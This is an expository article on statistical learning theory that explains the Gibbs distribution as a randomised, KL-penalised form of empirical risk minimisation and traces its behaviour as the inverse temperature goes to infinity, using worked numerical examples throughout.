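# The Gibbs distribution as randomised empirical risk minimisation, and its low-temperature limit

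## What are empirical risk minimisation, a prior and a Gibbs distribution?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a basic method in statistical learning theory that chooses, from a set of candidate prediction rules, one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The Gibbs distribution randomises this choice. Each candidate gets a probability that shrinks exponentially as its training error grows, and the learner draws a rule at random from that distribution. The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the probabilities fall. At β = 0 the training data have no influence, and as β grows without limit the draws concentrate on the rules that ERM could choose.

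### Examples, hypotheses and two kinds of error

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the subject with a teacher who wants to predict, from a student's average homework grade out of 100, whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher has last year's grades and results to learn from. Each student is an *example*, which pairs something the teacher observes (the grade) with something to predict (pass or fail). The theory assumes that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. If the exam changes completely between the two years, this assumption fails and the theory's guarantees no longer hold.

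A *hypothesis* h is a candidate prediction rule. For the teacher, it might be a cut-off, such as "predict a pass for anyone with 60 or more". For a neural network, it is the list of weights that determines what the network computes. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The default below is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, though other losses often make more sense. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so the two mistakes should not count equally.

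Averaging the loss over the n training examples gives the *empirical risk*, or training error:

L̂(h) = (1/n) × (loss of h on example 1 + … + loss of h on example n).

Under the 0-1 loss, L̂(h) is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. The *population risk* L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from the same source, which under the 0-1 loss is the probability of a mistake. The goal is a small L(h), but the learner can compute only L̂(h).

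The difference L(h) − L̂(h) is the *generalisation gap*. A rule that errs on 5% of the training data and on 12% of new cases has a gap of 7 percentage points. The *excess risk* is the difference between the rule's error on new cases and that of the best available hypothesis. If the best hypothesis errs on 10% of new cases, the same rule has an excess risk of 2 percentage points. A learner can have a tiny gap and a large excess risk, for instance if it always chooses a rule that is equally bad on the training data and on new cases.

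### Where ERM leaves the choice open

ERM returns a hypothesis with the lowest training error L̂(h). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) motivates this with the hope that training error and population risk are close enough that a hypothesis minimising training error also nearly minimises population risk.

Suppose the teacher has ten students. Those with grades 35, 41, 52, 57 and 63 failed, and those with 67, 74, 80, 88 and 93 passed. The school allows only three cut-offs: 50, 60 and 70. A cut-off of 50 makes three mistakes, because it passes the students with 52, 57 and 63. A cut-off of 60 makes one mistake, passing the student with 63, and a cut-off of 70 also makes one, failing the student with 67. Both 60 and 70 minimise the number of mistakes, so ERM can return either.

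The definition of ERM does not specify which of the two cut-offs to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define the minimisers as a set and let ERM return any member of it, while Alquier adds "a convention in case of a tie". The choice matters because the two cut-offs give different predictions for every future student with a grade in the sixties.

Ties become more of a problem as the set of hypotheses gets richer. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, study models flexible enough to reach very small training error even on random labels. In such a model, many hypotheses can be at or near the minimum. Some of these ties are harmless because, as Wang and Yang (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, many parameter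 values may define the same prediction rule. Ties matter when the tied rules disagree on new inputs.

ERM can also have no solution. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, note that a finite set of hypotheses always contains a minimiser but an infinite set may not. With the 0-1 loss a minimiser always exists, because the training error on n examples can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and the smallest value that occurs is the minimum. A smooth loss may have no minimiser, for example when a model has one weight w and its loss on its only training example is ln(1 + exp(−w)). This loss falls towards zero as w increases but never reaches it, so any weight can be improved on by a larger one.

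### Why a perfect training record can mean nothing

Even a unique minimiser may predict badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of learning which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. The papayas are spread evenly over a square of possible colours and softnesses, and the tasty ones fill exactly half of its area. Suppose a rule repeats the recorded answer for any papaya identical to one in the training data, and answers "not tasty" for any other. Its training error is 0 whatever the sample. But a new papaya practically never matches an old one exactly, so the rule answers "not tasty" practically every time, and its population risk is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin.

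Seldin gives a less contrived example that people use in practice, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. It is always right on the training data (barring identical inputs with different labels), because each training example is most similar to itself. It usually makes mistakes on new data.

If a hypothesis h is chosen without looking at the data, its training error L̂(h) equals its population risk L(h) on average over possible training sets. But ERM picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error, which favours hypotheses that did well by luck. For example, a worthless rule with population risk 1/2 gets ten out of ten examples right with probability 1/1024. Given 1,000 such rules whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one has a perfect record is about 62%, and ERM will then pick a rule with a perfect record.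 Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. He adds that the number of rules is not all that matters, because similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same training sets.

### The prior

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's remedy is to choose a restricted set of rules before seeing the data. For the papayas, these might be rules that mark out a rectangle of colours and softnesses as tasty. A *prior*, written π, is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the learner fixes before seeing the training data, so it can favour some rules over others instead of only including or excluding them. The teacher might put probability 0.5 on the cut-off of 50, 0.3 on 60 and 0.2 on 70. For a neural network, a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight.

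The name "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior often expresses someone's beliefs, but here it doesn't have to. Seldin calls it "an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound" and doesn't assume that it matches any real distribution of hypotheses. Perlaza and colleagues do use it to encode prior knowledge or side information, to steer the search towards hypotheses that will do well. A sensible prior helps, but the theorems that use it remain true even when it is badly chosen, though they become less informative.

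The standard theorems require the prior to be independent of the training sample. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) states that the prior may depend on the distribution that generates the data, but not on the particular sample. So the teacher may set the prior using results from a different year's students, but not from the ten students whose results are used to choose the cut-off.

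### Measuring the distance from the prior

Once the data arrive, the learner will want to shift probability towards hypotheses that fit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution ρ has moved from the prior π. It is the average, over hypotheses drawn from ρ, of the logarithm of ρ(h)/π(h):

KL(ρ, π) = sum over h of ρ(h) × ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ).

Take two hypotheses with prior probability 1/2 each, and let ρ give them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

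KL(ρ, π) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Putting all the probability on one of two hypotheses that each have prior probability 1/2 gives a KL divergence from the prior of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the prior had given that hypothesis probability 1/100, the divergence would have been ln 100, or about 4.6. In general, putting all the probability on a single hypothesis h gives a divergence of ln(1/π(h)), which is larger when π(h) is smaller.

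The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping ρ and π in the example changes it from 0.368 to 0.511, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if ρ gives positive probability to any set that has probability zero under π. A continuous prior, such as a bell curve, gives every single point probability zero, so the divergence is infinite when ρ puts all its probability on one point.

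### The Gibbs distribution

For a finite set of hypotheses, the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature β is

G_β(h) = π(h) × exp(−β L̂(h)) / Z_β,

where Z_β = sum over h of π(h) × exp(−β L̂(h)).

The factor π(h) is the prior probability of h. The exponential factor shrinks as training error grows, and β ≥ 0 sets how quickly. The denominator Z_β, the *partition function*, is the average of the exponential factor under the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. For a continuous set of hypotheses, exp(−β L̂(h)) / Z_β is the density of G_β relative to the prior, and an integral replaces the sum. The choice of an exponential over other decreasing functions follows from a minimisation problem that trades off training error against KL divergence.

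For the teacher's three cut-offs, with the prior above and β = 10, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Cut-off | Prior π(h) | Training error L̂(h) | exp(−10 L̂(h)) | Prior × discount | G₁₀(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.35 |

The partition function is the sum of the fifth column, about 0.209. The cut-off of 50 had the highest prior probability, but its probability falls to 12% because it made two more mistakes than either of the others. The cut-offs of 60 and 70 have the same training error, so they share the remaining probability in the ratio 3 to 2, as in the prior. The KL divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the prior is about 0.33.

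Under the 0-1 loss, each additional mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by exp(β/n). In the table, β equals n, so each mistake divides the weight by e, roughly 2.7. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, uses *low temperature* to mean that β exceeds n, in which case each mistake divides the weight by more than e.

The Gibbs distribution can exist even when ERM has no minimiser. If the loss is finite and non-negative, each discount is greater than 0 and at most 1, so its average under a prior that sums to one is also in that range, and we can divide by it. In the one-weight example with no minimiser, a bell-curve prior on w gives a well-defined Gibbs distribution at every β.

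The form of the Gibbs distribution comes from statistical mechanics. A system in thermal equilibrium at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Ludwig Boltzmann formulated this law in 1868, and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed its modern general form in 1902. Here, training error replaces energy and β replaces 1/kT. The sum that normalises the probabilities is called the partition function, a name taken from physics.

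Papers on learning use several names for the distribution. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification: The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning* (2007) uses "Gibbs posterior", now the usual term. "Posterior" here means only that the distribution may depend on the sample. It is a posterior in the full Bayesian sense if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data and β = n, because this reproduces Bayes' rule. The *Gibbs algorithm* draws a hypothesis from G_β and predicts with it.

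### Whose β?

From here on, β multiplies the average training loss L̂(h), not the sum of the n losses. Authors differ on both the scaling and the letter. Alquier writes λ for the same quantity, and *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) uses γ. Seldin writes λn and Wang and Yang write ωn, so their λ and ω multiply the summed loss and must be multiplied by n to get β. Singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters the data cannot uniquely determine, also uses β, but its exponent multiplies an average by nβ, so its β is the one used here divided by n.

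Perlaza and colleagues use the convention most likely to mislead. They minimise average training error plus λ times the KL divergence, so λ controls how strongly the distribution is kept near the prior. This makes β = 1/λ, and a larger λ means a higher temperature. With a thousand training examples, λ = 0.1 means β = 0.1 in Alquier's notation (almost the untouched prior), β = 10 in that of Perlaza and colleagues, and β = 100 in Seldin's.

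## Why is the Gibbs distribution a randomised form of empirical risk minimisation?

The Gibbs distribution is the solution to ERM with two changes. The learner chooses a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis, and the objective includes a penalty for moving that distribution away from the prior.

Suppose there are three hypotheses, A, B and C, with n = 100 training examples and the 0-1 loss. A gets 10 examples wrong, and B and C get 5 wrong each, so their training errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The prior gives A probability 0.90, B 0.09 and C 0.01. The prior puts most of its weight on the hypothesis with the highest training error, while ERM can select either B or C.

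### Choosing a distribution instead of a hypothesis

Let ρ be any distribution over hypotheses. If the learner draws a hypothesis from ρ, its training error is on average

E_ρ[L̂] = sum over h of ρ(h) × L̂(h),

the *mean training error* of ρ. For the prior in the example it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095.

Suppose the learner minimises this quantity over all distributions. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the minimum is 0.05, and a distribution reaches it exactly when all its probability is on B and C. Always choosing B, always choosing C and tossing a coin between them are therefore equally good. In general, if ERM has a solution, the best distributions are exactly those that put all their probability on empirical minimisers. So randomising alone neither lowers the minimum nor breaks the tie.

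This reasoning applies to a learner who draws one hypothesis and uses it. Alquier distinguishes this from aggregation, where the hypotheses vote or the learner averages their predictions. The calculations below don't cover the error of a vote, which is not the average of the individual hypotheses' errors.

### Adding a cost for leaving the prior

The second change is to add the KL divergence from the prior, divided by β, so that the learner minimises

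E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ, π)/β.

A small β makes divergence expensive, and a large β makes it cheap. The minimiser is G_β, and the proof takes only a few lines. The definition of the Gibbs distribution gives, for every hypothesis,

ln( G_β(h)/π(h) ) = −β L̂(h) − ln Z_β.

Take any ρ whose divergence from the prior is finite, and write out its divergence from G_β instead:

KL(ρ, G_β) = E_ρ[ ln(ρ/π) ] − E_ρ[ ln(G_β/π) ] = KL(ρ, π) + β E_ρ[L̂] + ln Z_β.

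Dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ, π)/β = −(1/β) ln Z_β + KL(ρ, G_β)/β.

The left-hand side is the quantity to minimise. On the right, the first term does not depend on ρ, and the second is never negative and is zero only when ρ = G_β. So G_β is the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −(1/β) ln Z_β. If ρ has infinite divergence from the prior, the left-hand side is infinite, so ρ cannot be a minimiser.

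The identity also gives the exact amount by which any other distribution falls short, namely KL(ρ, G_β)/β. Here are some candidates for the example at β = 100:

| Distribution | Mean training error | KL(ρ, π)/100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0.0950 | 0 | 0.0950 |
| All on A | 0.1000 | 0.0011 | 0.1011 |
| All on B | 0.0500 | 0.0241 | 0.0741 |
| All on C | 0.0500 | 0.0461 | 0.0961 |
| 0.9 on B, 0.1 on C | 0.0500 | 0.0230 | 0.0730 |
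| G₁₀₀ | 0.0529 | 0.0196 | 0.0724 |

B and C have the same training error, but putting all the probability on C gives a much larger penalty because C's prior probability is one ninth of B's. Splitting the probability between B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on B. The Gibbs distribution does slightly better than that split because it leaves about 6% of the probability on A, which raises the mean training error by 0.003 but lowers the penalty by slightly more.

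The result long predates its use in learning theory. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback and credits the general formula to 1976 work by the probabilists Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* states the identity for any bounded function of the hypothesis. Setting that function to −β L̂(h) gives the version above.

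### Why the weights are exponential

The exponential comes from the choice of penalty, because solving for ρ turns the logarithm in KL(ρ, π) into an exponential. A different penalty gives different weights. Perlaza and colleagues discuss swapping the two arguments of the divergence, so that the penalty is KL(π, ρ)/β. The solution then multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by (1/β)/(c + L̂(h)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. These weights decrease as a reciprocal of the training error, which is much slower than an exponential once the errors are large.

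In the example at β = 100, A has probability 0.18 under the swapped penalty and 0.057 under the Gibbs distribution. B and C still share the rest in the ratio 9 to 1. Both penalties give a randomised variant of ERM, so the case for the Gibbs form has to rest on other results that use KL(ρ, π), especially the theorems about error on new data.

When the set of hypotheses is finite, with M members, and the prior is uniform, the penalty KL(ρ, π) equals ln M minus the entropy of ρ, which measures how spread out ρ is. Since ln M is constant, the learner minimises mean training error minus entropy/β. A physical system at a fixed temperature makes the same trade-off between energy and entropy, and physicists call the minimum the free energy.

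### When the learner can't use G_β itself

For a large neural network, G_β is usually too complicated to write down or sample from exactly, but the identity gives a way to approximate it. Since −(1/β) ln Z_β is the same for every ρ, we can minimise the total over any smaller family of distributions to find the member with the lowest KL(ρ, G_β), without computing Z_β.

Alquier works through the family of bell curves. Let the prior on d weights be a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ for each weight, and let ρ be centred on m with standard deviation s. Then

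KL(ρ, π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) × ( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ),

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared entries of m. The learner only has to search over m and s. Statisticians call the result a *variational approximation*. It can be poor if G_β has several separate peaks, because a single bell curve can't cover them without also covering the space between.

### A budget instead of a price

The learner could also fix a limit on the divergence and look for the lowest mean training error within it:

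minimise E_ρ[L̂] subject to KL(ρ, π) ≤ c.

Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) state in *Decentralized Machine Learning with Centralized Performance Guarantees via Gibbs Algorithms* that if some β satisfies KL(G_β, π) = c, then G_β is the unique solution. This follows from the previous result, that G_β is the only minimiser of E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ, π)/β. If a distribution ρ satisfied KL(ρ, π) ≤ c and had a mean training error no higher than that of G_β, this sum would be no higher for ρ than for G_β, so ρ would have to be G_β.

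In the example, a budget of 1.96 on divergence from the prior allows a mean training error as low as 0.0529, which the Gibbs distribution reaches at β = 100. With a budget of 0.51, the lowest possible error is 0.0750, reached at β = 44.

The correspondence between the constrained and penalised problems ends once the limit on KL divergence from the prior is large enough to reach the minimum training error. The prior gave B and C a total probability of 0.1, so moving all the probability onto them requires a divergence of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which the 9 to 1 split attains. A limit of 2.5 allows that split, but it also allows putting everything on B, which has a divergence of 2.41. Both distributions have a mean training error of 0.05, so the solution is no longer unique, as in ERM. The penalised problem never has this tie at any finite β, because it favours the distribution with the smaller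 divergence when two fit equally well.

### A solution where ERM has none

ERM has no solution in the earlier model with one weight w and loss ln(1 + exp(−w)), but the penalised problem has one. Perlaza and colleagues prove that whenever the prior is a probability distribution, the penalised problem has a unique solution at every β > 0, whether or not ERM has a solution.

The penalty stops the weight from growing without bound. Let the prior on w be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting it to centre on m gives a divergence of m²/2 from the prior, which adds m²/(2β) to the total. At β = 100, a shift to 3 adds 0.045 and a shift to 10 adds 0.5. At a shift of 3 the mean training error is already below 0.09, so going on to 10 would reduce the error by less than 0.09 but increase the penalty by 0.455.

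The Gibbs distribution may not exist if the prior doesn't sum to one. Perlaza and colleagues allow such reference measures, including a flat measure that gives equal weight to every real number, which people use when they have no basis for preferring any region. With the squared loss (w − 1)², a flat measure produces a bell curve centred on 1. With the loss ln(1 + exp(−w)), the weight exp(−β L̂) approaches 1 as w grows, so its integral over the whole line, Z_β, is infinite and there is no Gibbs distribution at any β.

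The usual reasoning about KL divergence also fails for such measures. The divergence of a bell curve with standard deviation s from the flat measure is −½ ln(2πe s²), which is negative for wide curves and falls without limit as they widen. The penalty can then favour spreading probability ever further out, and a minimum may not exist.

### Penalised ERM

Many learning methods choose a single hypothesis by minimising its training error plus a penalty for that hypothesis. Wang and Yang describe Gibbs inference as a "distributional version" of this kind of estimation. The connection is easy to see for a finite set of hypotheses. If the learner may only use distributions with all their probability on one hypothesis h, the KL divergence is ln(1/π(h)) and the problem becomes

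minimise L̂(h) + ln(1/π(h))/β over single hypotheses h.

This is penalised ERM with a larger penalty for hypotheses with lower prior probability. Under a uniform prior the penalty is the same for every hypothesis, so it reduces to plain ERM.

G_β gives its highest probability to the hypothesis that penalised ERM chooses. In the example, penalised ERM chooses A for every β below 20 × ln 10 ≈ 46 and B for every β above it. The Gibbs probabilities change smoothly with β, and at the switching point they are 0.47 each for A and B and 0.05 for C. Near this point, a slight change in the data or in β can reverse the choice of penalised ERM, but it moves the Gibbs probabilities only slightly.

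With a continuous prior the difference is larger. A distribution concentrated on a single hypothesis has infinite KL divergence from the prior, so every solution of the penalised problem over distributions must be spread out. Penalised ERM avoids the infinity by using the prior's density in place of its probability. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation σ, the penalty on a weight w is w²/(2σ²β) plus a constant, which is the usual squared-weight penalty.

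A density depends on how we write the parameters, though. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is constant and adds no penalty. If we write the same model in terms of u = w², the density becomes 1/(2√u), which favours small values of u. Penalised ERM can therefore choose a different prediction rule when only the parametrisation changes. The Gibbs distribution over prediction rules stays the same, because it depends on the probability that the prior gives to sets of rules.

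### The prior's favourite

A still simpler method is to choose the hypothesis with the highest prior probability. Without any data, this is A, which has prior probability 0.9 but the highest empirical risk. If the prior is used only to break ties in ERM, it is B, which has a higher prior probability than C, the other minimiser. The Gibbs distribution instead gives A some probability at every finite β, and C always has one ninth of B's probability, however large β becomes.

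Perlaza and colleagues prove in general that when the loss is finite, G_β and the prior give probability zero to exactly the same sets. So at finite β, high training error can't rule out a set of hypotheses that has positive prior probability, and low training error can't give positive probability to a set that the prior excluded.

### The Bayesian posterior

The Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior when β = n and the loss is −ln p(z | h), where p(z | h) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to example z. The exponential factor is then the likelihood, meaning the probability that h gives to all the observed examples together:

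exp(−n L̂(h)) = p(z₁ | h) × … × p(zₙ | h),

and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by exactly this factor. The minimum of the penalised problem, multiplied by n, is −ln Z_n, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to the data. Other values of β give what Wang and Yang call the fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power β/n.

The 0-1 loss is not a negative log-likelihood, but a simple noise model connects the two. Suppose the true label disagrees with h's prediction with a fixed probability ε, independently for each example. A hypothesis with k mistakes out of n then has likelihood ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n−k). Apart from a factor common to all hypotheses, this is (ε/(1 − ε))^k. The Gibbs weight is exp(−βk/n), so the two agree when

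β = n × ln( (1 − ε)/ε ).

With 100 examples, β = 100 corresponds to a noise rate of about 27%. Assuming a noise rate of 5%, the error rate of B and C, requires β ≈ 294, which gives A a probability of less than one in 100,000. In this model, a larger β corresponds to a lower assumed noise rate.

Wang and Yang present the Gibbs distribution as a way to update on a loss directly, without specifying a full probability model. They note that ordinary Bayesian inference can give inconsistent estimates and understate uncertainty when its model is wrong. The drawback of the Gibbs distribution is that the learner has to choose β, whereas in Bayes' rule the likelihood fixes it.

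The two are alike in that updates accumulate. If a learner computes G_β on some data and then uses it as the prior for a second update, the exponents add. If the data are the same both times, updating at inverse temperatures β₁ and then β₂ gives the Gibbs distribution at β₁ + β₂ from the original prior. Perlaza and colleagues conclude that cooling in stages has no benefit over cooling in one step.

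The property is useful when each step uses different data. Bermudez and colleagues consider several organisations that can't share their datasets. The first computes a Gibbs distribution from its own data and passes it to the second, which uses it as a prior, and so on. If each sets its β in proportion to its share of the examples, the final distribution is identical to the one that a single learner would compute from all the data. For instance, with 60 and 40 examples and a target of β = 100, the two organisations would use β = 60 and β = 40. In practice, it is difficult to send a whole probability distribution over a network without distorting it.

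### What happens as β rises

At β = 0 every exponential factor is 1, so G_0 is the prior. To see what happens next, differentiate the probability of a hypothesis with respect to β. Write m(β) for the mean training error under G_β. Then

dG_β(h)/dβ = G_β(h) × ( m(β) − L̂(h) ).

A hypothesis therefore gains probability exactly when its training error is below the current mean. B and C gain throughout, while A loses. In a richer set, a hypothesis with middling error can gain at first, then lose once better hypotheses have brought the mean below its error.

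The same calculation gives the derivatives of −ln Z_β. Its first derivative is the mean training error:

d(−ln Z_β)/dβ = (1/Z_β) × sum over h of π(h) L̂(h) exp(−β L̂(h)) = m(β).

Differentiating again, with the formula for dG_β(h)/dβ, gives

dm(β)/dβ = sum over h of L̂(h) G_β(h) ( m(β) − L̂(h) ) = m(β)² − E_{G_β}[L̂²],

which is minus the variance of the training error under G_β. A variance is never negative, so the mean training error never rises as β increases. It falls strictly, unless every hypothesis that the prior allows has the same training error.

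For the three hypotheses, the values are as follows. The last row is the limit.

| β | A | B | C | Mean training error | Standard deviation of training error | KL(G_β, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.0950 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 44 | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.050 | 0.0750 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.0529 | 0.012 | 1.96 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0500 | 0 | 2.30 |

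At β = 44, a draw is about as likely to be A as to be one of the two better hypotheses, B and C. At β = n = 100, about 94% of draws are B or C. As β tends to infinity, this share tends to 100%, and B and C keep the ratio of their prior probabilities. Continuous priors require more care in the general limit theorems.

As β grows, the mean training error falls steadily, but its standard deviation rises from 0.015 to 0.025 before it shrinks. Perlaza and colleagues analyse this with a model in which hypotheses have only two possible training errors, 0 and 1. The variance falls from the start if the prior gives the better group a probability q of at least one half. Otherwise it rises until β = ln((1 − q)/q) and then falls. In the example, q = 0.1 and the two errors differ by 0.05 instead of 1, so the peak is at ln 9/0.05 ≈ 44. A prior that gives the good hypotheses very little probability can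 move the peak to a very large β, and until β reaches the peak, cooling makes the training error of a single draw less predictable.

### The divergence as an area

Since −ln Z_β is 0 at β = 0 and its slope is the mean training error m(β), it equals the area under the curve of m from 0 to β. Maurer and colleagues point out that this is well known in statistical mechanics but that work on generalisation seems to have overlooked it.

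The KL divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the prior follows. Taking the average of ln(G_β(h)/π(h)) = −β L̂(h) − ln Z_β over draws from G_β gives

KL(G_β, π) = −ln Z_β − β m(β).

The first term is the area under the curve, and the second is the area of a rectangle with width β and height m(β). So the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final value:

KL(G_β, π) = integral from 0 to β of ( m(γ) − m(β) ) dγ.

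For the three hypotheses at β = 100, the area under the curve is 7.24 and the rectangle is 5.29, which leaves 1.96 when calculated from the unrounded values. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses the same relation in the other direction, replacing the sum of β times the mean training error and the divergence with −ln Z_β, a single computable number.

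The divergence can only grow with β, because its derivative is β times the variance. How much it grows depends on how early the curve drops. If the prior had given A probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 and split the rest between B and C, the curve would start at 0.075 instead of 0.095 and fall almost at once. The divergence at β = 100 would then be 0.65 instead of 1.96, although the mean training error there would hardly differ (0.0503 instead of 0.0529). So the divergence depends on the whole curve and cannot be determined from the training error at the final temperature alone.

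The area above the curve has a meaning too. Perlaza and colleagues prove that the improvement in mean training error over the prior satisfies

m(0) − m(β) = ( KL(G_β, π) + KL(π, G_β) )/β.

The curve m divides the rectangle of width β between the heights m(β) and m(0) into two parts. The area below the curve is KL(G_β, π), and the area above it is KL(π, G_β). At β = 100 these areas are 1.96 and 2.26, which add up to the area of the rectangle, 100 × (0.0950 − 0.0529) ≈ 4.21, up to rounding.

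A similar formula holds for a single draw. For any hypothesis h, ln(G_β(h)/π(h)) is the area under the curve minus β L̂(h). At β = 100 this is 7.24 − 5 = 2.24 for B and 7.24 − 10 = −2.76 for A, so G₁₀₀ gives B about 9.4 times its prior probability and A about one sixteenth of its prior probability. Maurer and colleagues use these areas to bound the error on new data at low temperature, where the training error alone is too small to distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has fitted random labels.

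## Where do the draws end up as the inverse temperature goes to infinity?

With the three hypotheses A, B and C, B and C share all the probability in the limit, in the ratio of their prior probabilities. The limit is harder to find for continuous weights, because a single weight setting usually has prior probability zero, and so has Gibbs probability zero at every finite β. The training data stay fixed below, so L̂ is a fixed function of the hypothesis and only β changes.

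### The lowest training error the prior can reach

The Gibbs distribution gives no probability to sets that the prior excludes, so the minimum that matters may be higher than the one ERM finds. Following Perlaza and colleagues, let L̂_min be the lowest level at which the prior starts to have any probability:

L̂_min = the infimum of all t for which π(L̂ ≤ t) > 0.

The *empirical minimisers* are the hypotheses with training error exactly L̂_min. The *prior volume* V(ε) is the prior probability of coming within ε of that level:

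V(ε) = π( L̂ ≤ L̂_min + ε ).

By definition V(ε) is positive for every ε > 0, but V(0), the prior probability of the minimisers, can be zero. For example, suppose the model has one weight w with training error (w − 1)² and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Then L̂_min = 0, and V(0.01) is the prior probability that w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, about 0.048. V(0) is the prior probability that w equals 1, which is 0.

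### A bound on the probability of a bad draw

For every ε > 0 and every β,

G_β( L̂ ≥ L̂_min + ε ) ≤ exp(−βε/2) / V(ε/2).

The proof bounds two contributions to the partition function Z_β. Hypotheses with training error at least L̂_min + ε contribute at most exp(−β(L̂_min + ε)), since their total prior probability is at most 1. Hypotheses within ε/2 of the minimum contribute at least exp(−β(L̂_min + ε/2)) × V(ε/2), so Z_β is at least this large. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the bound. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) proves a version with ε/3 in which ordinary volume replaces the prior.

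Since V(ε/2) does not depend on β, the right-hand side tends to zero for any fixed ε. The division by V(ε/2) matters at moderate β, though. For A, B and C, let ε = 0.05, so that a bad draw means A. At β = 44, A has probability 0.50, which is greater than exp(−βε/2) = 0.33. Dividing by V(0.025) = 0.1 gives 3.3, which is a valid bound but an uninformative one because it exceeds 1. At β = 200 the bound is 0.067 and the true probability is about 0.0004.

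Solving for β shows how much cooling is enough. The probability of a bad draw is at most δ once

β ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/V(ε/2)) + ln(1/δ) ).

In the one-weight example, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this gives β ≈ 763, although an exact calculation shows that about 165 suffices. This value of β depends on the prior volume only through its logarithm, so even a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives β ≈ 231,000 for the same ε and δ.

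The mean training error m(β) converges as well. It is at most −(1/β) ln Z_β, because the difference between them is a KL divergence divided by β. Bounding Z_β from below as before gives, for any a > 0,

L̂_min ≤ m(β) ≤ L̂_min + a + ln(1/V(a))/β.

If we let β grow and then shrink a, we get m(β) → L̂_min. Perlaza and colleagues also prove this limit and show that m(β) is strictly above L̂_min at every finite β, unless almost all hypotheses under the prior have the same training error.

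These bounds concern only training error. How the probability is spread among hypotheses with nearly minimal error depends on the shape of L̂ around its minimisers.

### Minimisers with positive prior probability

Suppose first that V(0) > 0. Perlaza and colleagues call such a prior *consistent*. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs density by exp(βL̂_min) turns it into

exp( −β(L̂(h) − L̂_min) ) / E_π[ exp( −β(L̂ − L̂_min) ) ].

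The numerator is 1 at every β for a minimiser and tends to 0 for any other hypothesis. The denominator tends to V(0). So the limit is the prior conditioned on the minimisers, which gives each set of minimisers its prior probability divided by V(0) and all other hypotheses probability 0. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the prior, ln(1/V(0)), among all distributions that minimise the mean training error.

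This case also includes infinite sets of hypotheses under the 0-1 loss. The training error then changes in steps of 1/n, so V(ε) is the same for every ε below 1/n, and V(0) is positive. Every prior is therefore consistent under this loss, even for a network with continuous weights.

Convergence is also fast here. Every non-minimiser makes at least one more mistake than a minimiser, so the probability of drawing a non-minimiser is at most exp(−β/n)/V(0). If the prior gives the minimisers probability one in a million, then at β of about 18.4n, which is well inside the low-temperature range, a draw is a minimiser with probability at least 99%.

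### A single minimiser among continuous weights

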